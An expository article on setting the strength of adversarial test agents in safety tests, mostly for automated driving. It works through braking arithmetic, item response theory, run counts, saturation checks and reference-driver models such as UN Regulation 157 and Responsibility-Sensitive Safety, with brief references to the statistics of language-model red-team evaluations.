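# Setting the strength of adversarial test agents in safety testing

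## What an adversarial test agent is and why an unlimited one defeats every design

An adversarial test agent is a simulated opponent that tries to make a design fail during a safety test. The opponent is usually a pedestrian or another vehicle in tests of automated cars, and an intruding aircraft in tests of aircraft collision avoidance systems. For a language model, it can be a program that writes hostile prompts. Most car and aircraft tests run in simulation, where a crash does no damage and a tester can repeat an encounter thousands of times.

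The *system under test* is the design being tested, such as a driving controller, and the *test agent* is its opponent. A *scenario* is one run of the test, which consists of a starting state and whatever the test agent then does. The *failure event* is the outcome that the tester counts as a failure, such as a collision or a fall. The *strength* of a test agent is how difficult it makes the scenario for the system, on a scale that the tester has to state, such as the distance at which a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. A test *discriminates* if it gives different results for designs of different quality. A test that doesn't discriminate is of little use for choosing between two controllers or checking whether this month's version is safer than last month's.

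A test agent with no limit on its strength takes that property away. Testers nevertheless have a good reason to start with an adversary.

### Why testers use adversaries at all

Failures of a well-developed design are rare, and random testing tends to miss them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues argued in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) that a tester needs at least 1/ε random runs to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. For example, to show that a car crashes no more than once in 100 million miles, the manufacturer has to drive at least 100 million miles.

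The same group, at DeepMind, measured the problem in learned controllers of the time. One controller drove a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, and failed when it hit a wall. Another kept a simulated humanoid standing, and failed when the humanoid fell. The typical trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester would have needed more than 300,000 random episodes, which is more than the training itself had used, and a tester who stopped earlier might have recorded no failures at all.

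Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability of failure from the starting state, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the same controller, which failed more often and in related ways. Their adversary drew a batch of ordinary starting states, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the controller failed. In the median case, it found a failure after 5 driving episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and after 33 humanoid episodes, compared with 110,000.

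Adversarial testing was also better at telling robust controllers from weak ones in this study. The group compared 50 snapshots of the humanoid controller from different points in its training. In random tests, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing among those 36. Adversarial testing quickly found failures in the weak snapshots, and the snapshot it selected was more than three times as robust as the one selected by random testing.

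This adversary had two important limits. It chose only the starting state and did not interfere after that, and it chose only from states the controller would meet in normal operation. When estimating risk, the group also weighted each failure to correct for how much more often the adversary had sampled that kind of state, so the result still estimated the ordinary failure rate. An unlimited agent can interfere throughout the run and create states that the controller would not meet in normal operation.

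### A car, a pedestrian and two controllers

Suppose a car travels at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) and can only brake, not swerve. Its brakes slow it at 0.7 g, or about 6.9 m/s², so its braking distance, v²/(2a), is about 9.0 m. The car also keeps moving at full speed while the controller reacts. Controller A reacts in 0.2 s, adding 2.2 m, and stops the car in 11.2 m. Controller B reacts in 1.0 s, adding 11.1 m, and stops it in 20.1 m, so A is plainly the better controller.

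The test agent is a pedestrian who steps into the car's path and stands there. The step-out distance sets the agent's strength, and a shorter distance makes it stronger.

| Step-out distance | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | hits at 11.1 m/s | hits at 11.1 m/s |
| 5 m | hits at 9.2 m/s | hits at 11.1 m/s |
| 15 m | stops with 3.8 m to spare | hits at 8.3 m/s |
| 30 m | stops with 18.8 m to spare | stops with 9.9 m to spare |

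Both controllers hit a pedestrian who steps out at 5 m and avoid one who steps out at 30 m. If the tester records only whether a collision happened, the controllers' results differ at step-out distances between 11.2 m and 20.1 m, and scenarios outside that range do not help compare them.

If the test agent chooses the distance and is rewarded for collisions, it gains nothing by staying inside the band, because any distance below 11.2 m guarantees a collision with either car. Better engineering does not help much, since even a controller with no reaction time would need 9.0 m to stop at this speed. A more cautious design could drive slower to shorten its stopping distance, but every moving car needs some distance to stop, and the agent can always step out within it. Even a car that never moves cannot rule out a collision, because the pedestrian can walk into it.

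Arithmetic of this kind is in practical use. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which describes a method for generating collision scenarios with language models, counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the clear road ahead was longer than v²/(2a) plus 1.5 m, with a set at 6.5 m/s². For the car above the threshold would be 11.0 m, close to controller A's stopping distance. (The method also counts a collision as avoidable if the car had at least 5 m of room to the side.)

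### The general form of the argument

Let S be the set of actions open to the test agent, and let F(d, s) be 1 if design d fails when the agent takes action s, and 0 if it survives. A worst-case test gives each design the score

W(d) = max F(d, s),

where the maximum runs over every s in S. If S contains at least one defeating action for each design, then W(d) = 1 for every design, and the worst-case score is the same for all of them. The test still produces a result, but the result was settled when the tester chose S.

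The premise requires only that, for each design, the agent has some action that defeats it, not that a single scenario defeats them all. The action can differ between designs because the agent adapts to the one it faces. Adding actions to S can raise W(d) or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. A tester who makes the agent more capable, hoping for a more demanding test, therefore moves every design towards the same score.

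Taking the maximum over S also hides differences between designs. Suppose a tester drew step-out distances evenly between 0 and 40 m instead of letting an agent choose them. Controller A would fail in 28% of runs and controller B in 50%. The two designs fail over different ranges of S, which affects the average but not the maximum. But Uesato and colleagues documented a problem with averages, which is that almost every run of a good design is uneventful. So a tester wants an adversary's search power without the uniform failure that results from letting it search everywhere.

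Worst-case results are somewhat informative for a design that faces malicious attackers, because they show what a determined opponent could do. Most road users are not attackers, though, and a car's designers have to assume some cooperation from them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car on a priority road, which has to assume that drivers on the side roads will obey their stop signs. If the simulated drivers may break traffic rules without any stated conditions, they can create situations that no car could handle safely.

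### Ranking the designs by how hard they are to hit

Even if every design eventually fails, some may fail more slowly or take more effort to defeat. Behzadan and Munir (2018) built a benchmark on this idea in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward, to train a car whose only aim was to hit the car under test. The reward was 200 for a collision, minus the distance between the two cars. The agent was not penalized for reckless driving and did not have to leave the other car a way out.

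Behzadan and Munir tested two controllers in TORCS. One was trained with deep reinforcement learning. The other, a driver program called Olethros, used model-predictive control, which plans by simulating the next few moments. Since the adversarial agent could hit both, they compared how long it had needed to train against each and how soon it then caused a collision. A second version of their paper also compared the damage from the collisions.

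| Measure (averages over 100 runs) | Model-predictive controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes until the agent converged | 470 | 890 |
| Time to collision | 22.44 s | 51.31 s |
| Agent's optimal return (accumulated reward) | 13,900 | 15,400 |
| Damage incurred | 44.7% | 46.4% |

The learned controller looks about twice as good on the first two measures, and Behzadan and Munir concluded that it was more resilient to direct collisions. The other two measures, the agent's return and the damage, do not support that ranking. The agent earned a higher return against the learned controller, which Behzadan and Munir interpreted as a sign of lower robustness, and they described that controller as "more resilient but less robust". The two controllers differed little in damage.

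The secondary measures may not compare controllers reliably either. The number of training episodes depends on the test agent's learning algorithm as much as on the controller. Behzadan and Munir acknowledged that different learning models may give different results, and asked testers to keep the model fixed across a comparison. Even then, the test agent could need more training against a controller because that controller behaves erratically, which is undesirable in traffic. Time to collision has a similar weakness, since a car can delay being rammed by driving faster. The experiment also included no comparison with ordinary traffic, so it doesn't show whether a controller that evades a persistent pursuer for 51 seconds is also better at avoiding the accidents that happen on real roads.

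Impact speed is a more promising candidate, because a slower collision does less harm whatever caused it. In the pedestrian example, it separates the controllers at 5 m, where A hits at 9.2 m/s and B at 11.1 m/s. But this works only if the test agent isn't rewarded for faster impacts. If it is, it will step out within 2.2 m, before either controller brakes, and both cars will hit at 11.1 m/s. The general argument therefore applies to impact speed too. A secondary measure can distinguish between designs when something keeps the agent from maximising it, but that is itself a limit on the agent.

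Secondary measures such as collision type help engineers diagnose failures. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) ran a test agent at one fixed intensity against several driving policies. A rule-based planner that follows lanes and a standard car-following model had identical failure rates of 51.43%, but their collisions differed in kind. The lane-following planner failed mostly through side impacts when the agent cut in aggressively. An engineer can learn from this difference what to repair, but not which policy is safer.

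### Crash rates near the ceiling

A well-known later example is *CRASH* (2024), by Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl. It used a two-lane highway with only two vehicles, the car under test and a test agent that started from one of eight positions around the car. The agent earned a large reward for a collision and smaller ones for closing in. After training, it crashed into a car driven by a rule-based planner in 97% of episodes and one driven by a learned planner in 90%.

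Engineers can learn very little from some of these collisions. When the agent started behind the tested car, it soon learned to speed up and rear-end it. Kulkarni and colleagues conceded that "not all collisions are equally informative" and proposed that future work reward the agent for crashes in which the tested car is clearly at fault.

It is hard to tell from the gap between 97% and 90% whether the learned planner is slightly better, because retraining the agent alone can change a planner's crash rate by much more than 7 points. In the second half of the study, the group retrained the learned planner against the agent, then retrained the agent against the improved planner, and so on for five rounds. In the first round, retraining the planner cut its crash rate from 86% to 40%, but retraining the agent then raised it to 87%, a change of 47 points. In the later rounds, each newly trained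 agent still hit the latest planner in 67% to 77% of episodes. A trained agent only approximates the maximum in the formula above, so some of the 7 points may reflect how well each agent happened to learn.

The pattern persists with much newer driving systems. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compared planners in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with marks for safety and comfort. A run ends at the first collision. Look replaced only the planner in UniAD, a neural network that turns camera images into a driving plan, with a textbook one, so both planners worked from the same perception. With a car standing in the road, UniAD's planner scored 26.6 and the textbook planner scored 45.4. When an inserted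 car steered at the tested car, they scored 13.9 and 12.9, a difference well within the margin of error.

Look traced the loss of the advantage to timing. UniAD's forecasts did not predict that the other car would turn towards the tested one, so neither planner had a useful warning. In the runs where the textbook planner lost most, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already gone past when the attacker arrived, while the slower textbook planner was still in the attacker's path. Speed decided the outcome in those runs, which raises the same doubt as using time to collision to measure safety.

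HUGSIM sorts its 436 scenarios into four tiers, which form a rough scale of adversary strength. According to *HUGSIM* (2024), the medium tier has cars that stand still, drive slowly or stop suddenly. An aggressive car first appears in the hard tier, and in the extreme tier it attacks more often and favours its most aggressive paths. *PlanWAM* (2026) adds that attackers in the extreme tier aim to intercept the tested car's predicted path. *TerraTransfer* (2026) notes that some of these attackers may pass through other vehicles on the way to a collision.

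Look's comparison includes seven sets of scores on the same scenarios, two of them for UniAD's own planner.

| Tier | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 42.0 | 79.8 | 37.8 |
| Medium | 8.5 | 55.6 | 47.1 |
| Hard | 7.7 | 34.8 | 27.1 |
| Extreme | 6.3 | 14.1 | 7.8 |

The systems differ most in the medium tier and least in the extreme one. Two evaluations of UniAD gave 9.6 and 6.3 in the extreme tier, a difference of over 40% of the whole range of scores in that tier. However, HUGSIM's attackers are strong but not unlimited, so the tier may still separate some designs. Look also lists a system called DriveZero at 28.7 in the extreme tier, but on a different version of the simulator, so the comparison is only indicative.

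Other road users can make a test uninformative even when they are not hostile. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving systems among vehicles that replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the tested car. Between 39% and 47% of runs ended in a collision, and in most of these the tested car was not at fault. Typically it slowed down or left its recorded path, and a replayed vehicle hit it from behind. When the vehicles were allowed to brake for the tested car, collisions of this sort fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. Collisions that were the tested car's fault went from 113 to 139, which was not a statistically significant change. The replayed vehicles had no goal, but because nothing made them avoid a crash, many of the collisions had little to do with how well the tested car drove.

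Agents built to cause collisions produce many that a careful and competent driver would not avoid either. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the tested car's response in collisions from three adversarial scenario generators with that of a reference driver, a fixed model of careful and competent driving. The reference driver avoided 7.3% of the collisions from one generator, 21.1% from another and 44.8% from the third, and crashed in the rest.

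## How to tell whether a test can separate good designs from bad ones

Before doing the full set of runs, a tester can use simple statistics and a small pilot to find out whether a test can separate good designs from bad ones. Both are based on the *failure curve*, which plots a design's probability of failure against the strength of the test agent.

### The failure curve

Against a weak agent a design almost never fails, and against a strong enough one it almost always does. In between, the probability usually climbs in an S shape, and the logistic function is a convenient formula for it:

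p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s − b)))

Here s is the agent's strength and p(s) is the probability that the design fails at that strength. The design fails half its runs at strength b, so a better design has a higher b. The steepness, a, determines how quickly the design goes from mostly surviving to mostly failing as the agent gets stronger. If a is zero, the probability of failure is the same at every strength.

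The two controllers in the pedestrian example had no randomness, so each failure curve was a vertical step. Most tests include sensor noise, varied starting positions and other randomness, which spread the step into a slope.

Two new designs, A and B, both have a = 2. A has b = 4 and B has b = 5, so B is better at every strength. (Real failure curves can cross, in which case neither design is better at every strength.) At strength 4.5, A fails 73% of its runs and B fails 27%. At strength 1 both almost always survive, and at strength 8 both almost always fail.

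### Why a failure probability near one half is most informative

The same formula is the standard model in item response theory, a branch of statistics that developed around school and aptitude tests. There, the formula gives the chance that a test-taker of a given ability answers a question of a given difficulty correctly. In a safety test, the design is the test-taker, the scenario is the question, b is the ability and s is the difficulty.

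The theory also measures how much one pass-or-fail result tells the tester about b. This quantity, the Fisher information, is the square of the rate at which p changes with b, divided by the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p). For the logistic curve, p changes with b at a rate of −a·p(1 − p), so the information is

I = a²p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If a tester is already almost certain that a design will fail, the tester learns very little from seeing it fail. For design A, one run at strength 4 gives as much information about b as roughly 100 runs at strength 1.

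The other factor, a², matters just as much. Suppose a scenario includes a random event that destroys half of all designs, regardless of their quality. Its failure probability is one half, but a is zero and the result gives no information about quality. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the equivalent point about attacks on language models. If an attack has a 90% chance of working on an unsafe model and a 10% chance on a safe one, a single failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the chance is 90% on both, a failed attack provides no evidence. The success rate against unsafe models is the same in both cases, so a tester can't judge an attack by that figure alone.

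### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two designs, the tester needs to know how many runs to give each. A common approximation is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

where n is the number of runs per design. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equal designs to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The value z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which statisticians call the power of the test. The formula is the pass-or-fail case of a general one for comparing two averages, which Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, sets out.

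At strength 4.5 the two variances add up to 0.393 and the squared difference in failure rates is 0.214. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.393 / 0.214, or just under 15 runs per design. The same calculation at other strengths gives:

| Strength | A fails | B fails | Runs needed per design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.03% | about 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.25% | about 660 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 94 |
| 4 | 50% | 11.9% | 20 |
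| 4.5 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 15 |
| 5 | 88.1% | 50% | 20 |
| 6 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 94 |
| 7 | 99.75% | 98.2% | about 660 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.75% | about 4,800 |

An agent that is too strong wastes as many runs as one that is too weak. Raising the strength from 4.5 to 8 multiplies the number of runs needed to compare the same two designs by more than 300. Outcomes vary less at the extremes, which alone would reduce the number of runs needed, but the gap between the designs shrinks much faster.

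The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1% rate of harmful output from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,670 prompts per model. Testers using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that difference only 23% of the time.

These run counts are rough because the formula assumes that failure rates vary from sample to sample in a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, which is a poor assumption for small samples and for probabilities near 0 or 1. At strength 1, a tester who makes 4,800 runs per design should expect about 12 failures from A and one or two from B, and counts that small don't follow a bell curve. At strength 4.5, the failure rates are moderate, but 15 runs is a small sample. A slightly different version of the formula, in *Statistical primer*, gives 18 runs. The typical result of 15 runs per design is 11 failures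 for A and 4 for B. That difference is significant under Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on the bell curve (p = 0.027), but with one fewer failure for A it is not (p = 0.066). A tester who plans to use an exact test should allow a little over 20 runs per design.

The usual error bars are misleading in the same cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, note that if a system passes or fails every item, the standard interval shrinks to zero width, as though the result were certain. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well for small samples. If a design survives all 15 runs, the Wilson interval for its failure rate is 0 to 20%.

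The formula also assumes independent runs. If a tester makes ten variants of each road scene, the outcomes within a scene tend to be alike. A standard correction multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scene and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 15 runs needed become 29. Runs against a single trained agent are not fully independent either, because they all depend on what that agent learned.

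### Item response theory in AI and driving tests

Most recent applications of item response theory are to language models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted a logistic model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. It treated each prompt as an exam question and the response the benchmark rewards as a correct answer. Within every benchmark, the steepness a varied roughly tenfold between prompts. Because information scales with a², two prompts with the same failure probability could differ a hundredfold in the information they provide.

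The group then tested models adaptively, choosing each new prompt by how informative it would be at the model's current estimated ability. On three benchmarks, about ten prompts chosen this way predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the number of prompts grew, and with 50 prompts random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Choosing informative scenarios therefore helps most when only a few runs are possible.

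The most informative scenarios also change as designs improve. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) simulated a model that improved steadily during training and found that the most informative questions in one benchmark were very different at the start and end of training. A test agent tuned to older designs may therefore be too weak to separate newer ones.

A test built this way does not estimate an everyday failure rate. As *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) notes, the pass rate on questions selected for how much information they provide may differ from the pass rate on the whole benchmark. Similarly, design A's 73% at strength 4.5 helps compare it with B, but it does not show how often A would fail in service.

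There is much less evidence from driving. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) applied the theory to driving safety, but with synthetic data for ten invented systems in six environments. The fitted steepness was 3.69 for dense urban driving at night and 1.56 for a sunny suburb. These results check the fitting method, but testers can't yet use them to tell which conditions separate good designs from bad ones in real cars.

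*Inverse Suitability* (2026) uses a model closer to a failure curve, in which difficulty is a smooth function of physical conditions and the outcome depends on the gap between that difficulty and a rider's skill. It recovered the riders' skill with a correlation of 0.96, again on synthetic data. The method works only if the riders and conditions overlap enough to link them all. Tests of designs need the same overlap. If design A runs only in easy scenarios and design B only in hard ones, a tester can't tell whether a difference in failures comes from the designs or the scenarios.

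Real driving tests are still some way from this kind of analysis. According to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), the field has not yet answered the basic question of when a tester has run enough scenarios to stop.

### A pilot with designs of known quality

The run counts above depend on the failure curves, which a tester doesn't know at the outset but can estimate roughly with a pilot. The tester picks three designs whose ranking is clear: a deliberately poor one, an ordinary one and the best available. The poor design might be an early training snapshot, or the ordinary controller with an added reaction delay. The tester then runs all three through the same scenarios at a few widely spaced adversary strengths.

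Suppose the ordinary design is A, the best is B, and the poor one has b = 2 with the same steepness. With 20 runs per design at each of four strengths, or 240 runs in all, the expected numbers of failures are:

| Strength | Poor (b = 2) | Ordinary (b = 4) | Best (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The test is saturated at strength 7 and nearly saturated at strength 1. At strength 3 it easily distinguishes the poor design from the other two, but can't separate the ordinary design from the best. At strength 5 it separates the ordinary design from the best (p = 0.014 by the exact test), but the poor and ordinary designs get similar scores. A tester who checked only that the poor design did badly might choose strength 3 and then find that two good candidates get the same score. A pilot for a test meant to choose between good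 candidates has to separate the ordinary design from the best one.

Tests of human drivers rely on the same idea. *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* (Wu, Sun and Gu, 2021) checks a new test by comparing the scores of 54 novice drivers and 47 experienced ones. For language models, Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability, so that testers can measure how often their procedure finds it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report that rate.

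Three designs are too few to check individual scenarios, but with more, a tester can also calculate the correlation between the designs' results on each scenario and their total results on all the others. A correlation near zero suggests that the scenario measures chance or something unrelated to the rest of the test. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) did this with 30 scenarios and only seven language models, and found an average correlation of 0.61.

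The final comparison should use fresh runs. If a tester picks the strength or scenarios with the largest gap in the pilot, some of those picks will be due to luck, and the gap will tend to shrink when the test is repeated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their language models into two halves, finding the 25 AdvBench prompts that discriminated most in one half, and checking the same prompts in the other. The prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination without a statistical correction for small samples, and 68% with it.

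### Signs of saturation

Several signs suggest that a test is saturated or close to it:

- Every design's failure rate is within a few points of 0% or 100%.
- The deliberately poor design does about as well as the best one.
- A change that ought to matter, such as halving a controller's reaction time, does not move the score.
- The ranking changes when the tester repeats the runs with new random seeds or retrains the agent.
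- Failures look the same whatever the design. For example, every collision happens before any controller has begun to brake.

For a numerical check, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap. If R is the ratio of the two, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is lost in the noise. They found saturation in 29 of 60 language model benchmarks. Applied to designs A and B with 100 runs each and their expected failure rates, the formula gives an index of 0.85 at strength 8 and practically zero at strength 4.5. (Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items in place of the number itself, because their benchmarks differ so much in size.)

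A high index can also result from having too few runs to reveal a real difference. Akhtar and colleagues therefore call it saturation only when the top scores are also near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow, and otherwise call it stagnation. A tester can make a similar distinction from the failure rates. If they are all near 0% or 100%, changing the agent's strength will help far more than adding runs. If they are all near 50%, the strength may be right, and the likely explanations are too few runs, designs that really are equal, or scenarios decided by chance.

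### Graded outcomes

A pass-or-fail result discards much of what happened in a run. A tester could instead record by how much the car missed the pedestrian, its speed at impact, or how long the design lasted before it failed. Cancer trials often discard similar detail by counting a treatment as a success if tumours shrink by at least 30%. *A response‐adaptive randomization procedure for multi‐armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes* notes that splitting a continuous measurement into two categories like this loses statistical power.

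For designs A and B, the loss from recording only pass or fail depends heavily on the strength. Suppose each run produces a safety margin equal to b − s plus random variation, and the design fails when the margin is negative. If the random variation has the spread implied by a = 2, this model reproduces the two failure curves exactly. The average margins of A and B then differ by 1 at every strength, so a tester who records the margin needs about 13 runs per design to see the difference, whether the strength is 1, 4.5 or 8. A tester who records only pass or fail needs two more runs per design at strength 4.5 and nearly 4,800 more at strength 8.

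Unlike this ideal margin, real measurements rarely cover the whole range. Miss distance is zero in every collision, so it separates designs when nearly all survive but not when nearly all crash. Impact speed does the reverse, but it stops separating designs once the agent is so strong that neither car has time to brake. If a run ends safely, the tester learns only that the design's time to failure is longer than the run. A tester who wants graded results across a wide range of strengths may need one measure for survivals and another for failures.

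A graded measure can also rank designs by something other than safety, as time to collision does when it gives a car a better score for driving fast. Hazard tests for human drivers have often scored reaction time, but Wu and colleagues warn that it may not separate novice from experienced drivers in developing countries, where drivers meet hazards more often. In drug trials, a substitute measure counts as evidence only if it predicts the outcome that matters, and Kaur argues for the same standard in AI safety tests. A tester can check a graded measure in the pilot, at a strength where pass-or-fail results separate the designs. If miss distance or impact speed ranks the designs differently there, it is a poor guide at strengths where the pass-or-fail results are saturated.

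A graded measure that agrees with actual failures for one kind of design may not do so for another, so a tester who replaces a rule-based planner with a learned one has reason to check again. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way language models solved tasks could predict their performance on harder ones. It used tasks that all the models had solved, so their pass-or-fail scores were identical. When another language model compared the transcripts in pairs, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than from the saturated scores alone. Simple features such as transcript length gave no statistically significant improvement, and neither did scoring each transcript separately. But the paired comparisons failed to beat the saturated scores in four of ten earlier test periods in mathematics and science. When calibrated on models from late 2024,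 they underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which worked through problems at length before answering.

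## Deciding which failures count against the design

If testers count every collision, they blame the design for some that no driver could have avoided. They need a stated rule for which collisions to discard, because deciding case by case would let them excuse almost anything.

Under the usual rule, a failure is *avoidable* if another specified response, normally that of a reference driver, would have prevented it in the same scenario. An avoidable failure is *attributable* to the system under test, meaning it counts against the design.

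### Replaying a collision with a reference driver

Testers apply this rule with a counterfactual replay, which has four steps:

1. The tester runs the scenario until the system under test fails, and records how the test agent moved.
2. The tester fixes the test agent's trajectory and puts the reference driver in control of the tested car.
3. The simulator runs the scenario again from the same starting state.
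4. The failure counts if the reference driver avoids the collision. If the reference driver crashes too, the tester discards the failure.

Xiao and colleagues state the rule formally. Let T be the test agent's trajectory, and let C be 1 if a run ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. A collision is attributable when

C(system under test, T) = 1 and C(reference driver, T) = 0.

In the pedestrian example, suppose the reference driver has the same car and reacts in 0.75 s. The car covers 8.3 m before braking starts and 9.0 m while braking, so it stops in 17.3 m. If the pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead, controller B hits the pedestrian and the reference driver does not, so B's failure counts. At 15 m, both hit the pedestrian, so the tester discards B's failure, even though controller A stops in time.

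Fixing the test agent's trajectory matters because an unlimited agent could otherwise adapt and hit the reference driver too, and the tester would then discard every failure. With the trajectory fixed, the replay shows only whether the reference driver could have avoided this particular collision.

The tester also has to remove the tested system's emergency braking from the recording before the reference driver takes over. Otherwise the reference driver benefits from the system's braking as well as its own.

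### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

Two widely discussed reference drivers come from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems for motorways. In an annex to the regulation, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) divides critical scenarios into preventable and unpreventable ones, according to how a "competent and careful human driver" would perform in simulation. In the three kinds of scenario the annex covers, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the car, leaves the lane and reveals a slower vehicle, or brakes suddenly in front.

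The regulation offers two models of the competent driver as guidance, and both can only brake. The first comes from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, and the second is the Fuzzy Safety Model.

| | Japanese model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in when | the other vehicle is over 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | the two vehicles' predicted paths conflict |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
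| Braking | always builds to about 7.6 m/s² | graded, up to 6 m/s² |
| Shortest stop from 40 km/h | about 24 m | about 21 m |

In a cut-in, the Japanese model brakes only if a collision is less than 2 s away at the current speeds. It then brakes fully, whether the danger is slight or severe.

The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes in proportion to the danger. It first checks whether the other vehicle is moving into the car's path, and then computes two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score reflects whether the car could stop if the vehicle ahead braked hard. It depends on two distances, in metres:

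d_safe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2

d_unsafe = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, in m/s. The first formula assumes that the car brakes comfortably, at 4 m/s², and the second that it brakes hard, at 6 m/s². Both assume that the other vehicle can brake at 7 m/s². The model subtracts a 2 m margin from the gap between the vehicles. The score is 0 if the remaining gap is longer than d_safe, 1 if it is shorter than d_unsafe, and scaled proportionally in between.

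The critical score works similarly for an imminent collision. If the critical score is zero, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² times the proactive score. If it is above zero, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the critical score. As the example car approaches a stationary obstacle, the modelled driver does not brake at 30 m, but brakes at 1.5 m/s² at 25 m, 5.1 m/s² at 21 m and the full 6 m/s² below 18.6 m.

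The choice of model can decide the result of a test. Controller B stops in 20.1 m, which is shorter than either model's stopping distance. If a tester applied these models to the pedestrian, the reference driver would crash in every scenario where B crashes, so none of B's crashes would count against it. The regulation does not use the models for pedestrians, but the same thing can happen in any test where the reference driver is a little slower than the design.

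A draft UN global regulation still required automated systems to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). UN News (2026) described the requirement similarly that June.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another common reference is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. RSS is a set of rules about the distances a car should keep. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

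d = v_r ρ + ½a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. During its response time ρ, the rear car is still accelerating at a, the most the rules allow, and it then brakes at only b_min, the least they require.

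If the front object is stationary, the rear car does not accelerate, ρ is 0.75 s and b_min is 0.7 g, the formula gives the same 17.3 m as the reference driver above. If the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² while it responds, the distance rises to 20.5 m.

A tester can turn RSS into a reference driver by having the replayed car brake once the gap falls below the safe distance. The result depends on the values of a, ρ, b_min and b_max, which the formula does not specify. A tester who reports that a collision was avoidable under RSS therefore also has to report those values.

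### Comparing the models with real drivers

If the reference driver is less capable than a competent person, the tester excuses failures that a person would have avoided, and if it is more capable, the tester blames the design for collisions that no person could have avoided.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, checked both of the regulation's models against 38 real near-crashes from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a slower vehicle had cut in front of the driver. The group removed the driver's evasive braking, so that the car continued at a constant speed. With no response, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. The group then let each model take over.

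| | Japanese model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human driver | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The Japanese model crashed in three events that ordinary drivers had survived. In all three, the other vehicle moved sideways quickly. The model waits for that vehicle to leave the middle of its lane, then takes the same time to respond however urgent the situation is. A fast cut-in therefore leaves it too little time to avoid a crash.

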